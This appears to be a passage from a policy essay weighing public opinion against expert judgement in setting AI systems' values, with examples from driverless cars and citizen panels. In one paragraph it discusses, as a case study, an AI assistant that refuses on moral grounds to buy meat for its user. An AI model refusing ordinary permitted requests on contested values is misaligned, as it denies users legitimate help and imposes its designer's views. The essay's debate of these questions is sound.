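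One argument for binding designers and regulators to public opinion is that large groups judge well. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about majorities choosing between a right and a wrong answer. If each voter is right 55% of the time and votes independently, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost always. If each voter is right only 45% of the time, the larger group is almost always wrong. Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters rarely meet the theorem's conditions, though weaker versions exist, and that it could also apply to a group of experts. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty that motivated the vote.

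They find more promise in the argument that building contested values into a system can coerce people. It needs four claims, and they see difficulties with each:

| Claim | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A designer's values can coerce the people who use a system | They cannot if people can easily use something else |
| This coercion would be unjustified | Calling coercion wrong is itself a value judgement, and a rule for acting under moral uncertainty might justify the designer's choice |
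| A democratic procedure would justify it | The procedure needs a justification too, and people may agree on too little to regulate the system |
| Experts cannot prevent it | They could make sure that several systems with different values remain available |

Their example is an AI assistant that refuses on moral grounds to buy meat. A user who can switch to another assistant or walk to a shop is no more coerced than the customer of a vegan supermarket. She might be coerced if that assistant became the standard way to shop, and the company that set its values would then be coercing her through the software.

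Steingrüber and Baum discuss a system's users, but their argument is stronger for people who never chose the system. A cyclist cannot switch to streets where cars are programmed with different values, and a kidney patient cannot join a rival national waiting list. The coercion argument therefore covers the people whom the opt-out argument leaves out. It also requires that public opinion be more than information for officials, because officials who are free to ignore someone's view can hardly justify their decisions by her participation. For people who cannot leave, it seems to require at least a limit that officials must respect, set by a procedure in which those people are represented.

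Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts and democratic methods may each be insufficient alone. They recommend combining the two, with safeguards against AI monopolies and against systems whose values are too uniform, but do not settle which decisions should go to experts and which to the public.

### A fair procedure can produce a bad rule

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that a legitimate procedure can still produce bad norms, since majorities have often endorsed discrimination. They want AI systems to aim for competence while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful, whatever people prefer. Public and local preferences would govern tone, language, and tradeoffs such as growth against conservation, where no outside standard shows that one side is right.

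As evidence, they cite a survey in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. They worry that an assistant trained on such views would help people with bribery. But "never" is the strictest possible answer, so the figure does not show that the other respondents approve of bribes, and many people who pay bribes would like to live without them. The general point holds even if this example is weak, because a panel could follow every rule of fair deliberation and still recommend something cruel.

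The distinction also applies in the other direction, because thinking of a good norm does not give anyone the authority to impose it. The fixed constraints also settle few of the disputes over driverless cars. A car can be competent, accurate and lawful whether it leaves cyclists a little more room or a little less. By Kazeev and Phan's own test, this is a legitimate tradeoff on which the public's views should count.

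### Choosing a degree for each decision

How much authority public opinion should have depends on the decision. Neither the public nor a commission of experts should have the power to make cars protect men before women. But there are several defensible ways to divide risk between passengers and cyclists, and cyclists cannot avoid the result. A representative panel that has heard the evidence could reasonably set a limit, such as the largest share of injuries that cyclists may suffer, and leave engineers to decide how to meet it. A survey should not set that limit, because its respondents have not heard the evidence or discussed it with each other. Where users can choose for themselves, as with a chatbot's tone, a survey need only inform the default setting.

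For many other decisions, "follow or explain" is a sensible minimum. It adds little work, and it lets officials reject a prejudice openly instead of quietly ignoring the people who hold it. But an official can satisfy it with a poor explanation. Amsterdam could have published a reply to its Participation Council and still continued the pilot. The duty would be more useful if elected councillors or a court could send a decision back whenever the reasons failed to address the public's main objection.
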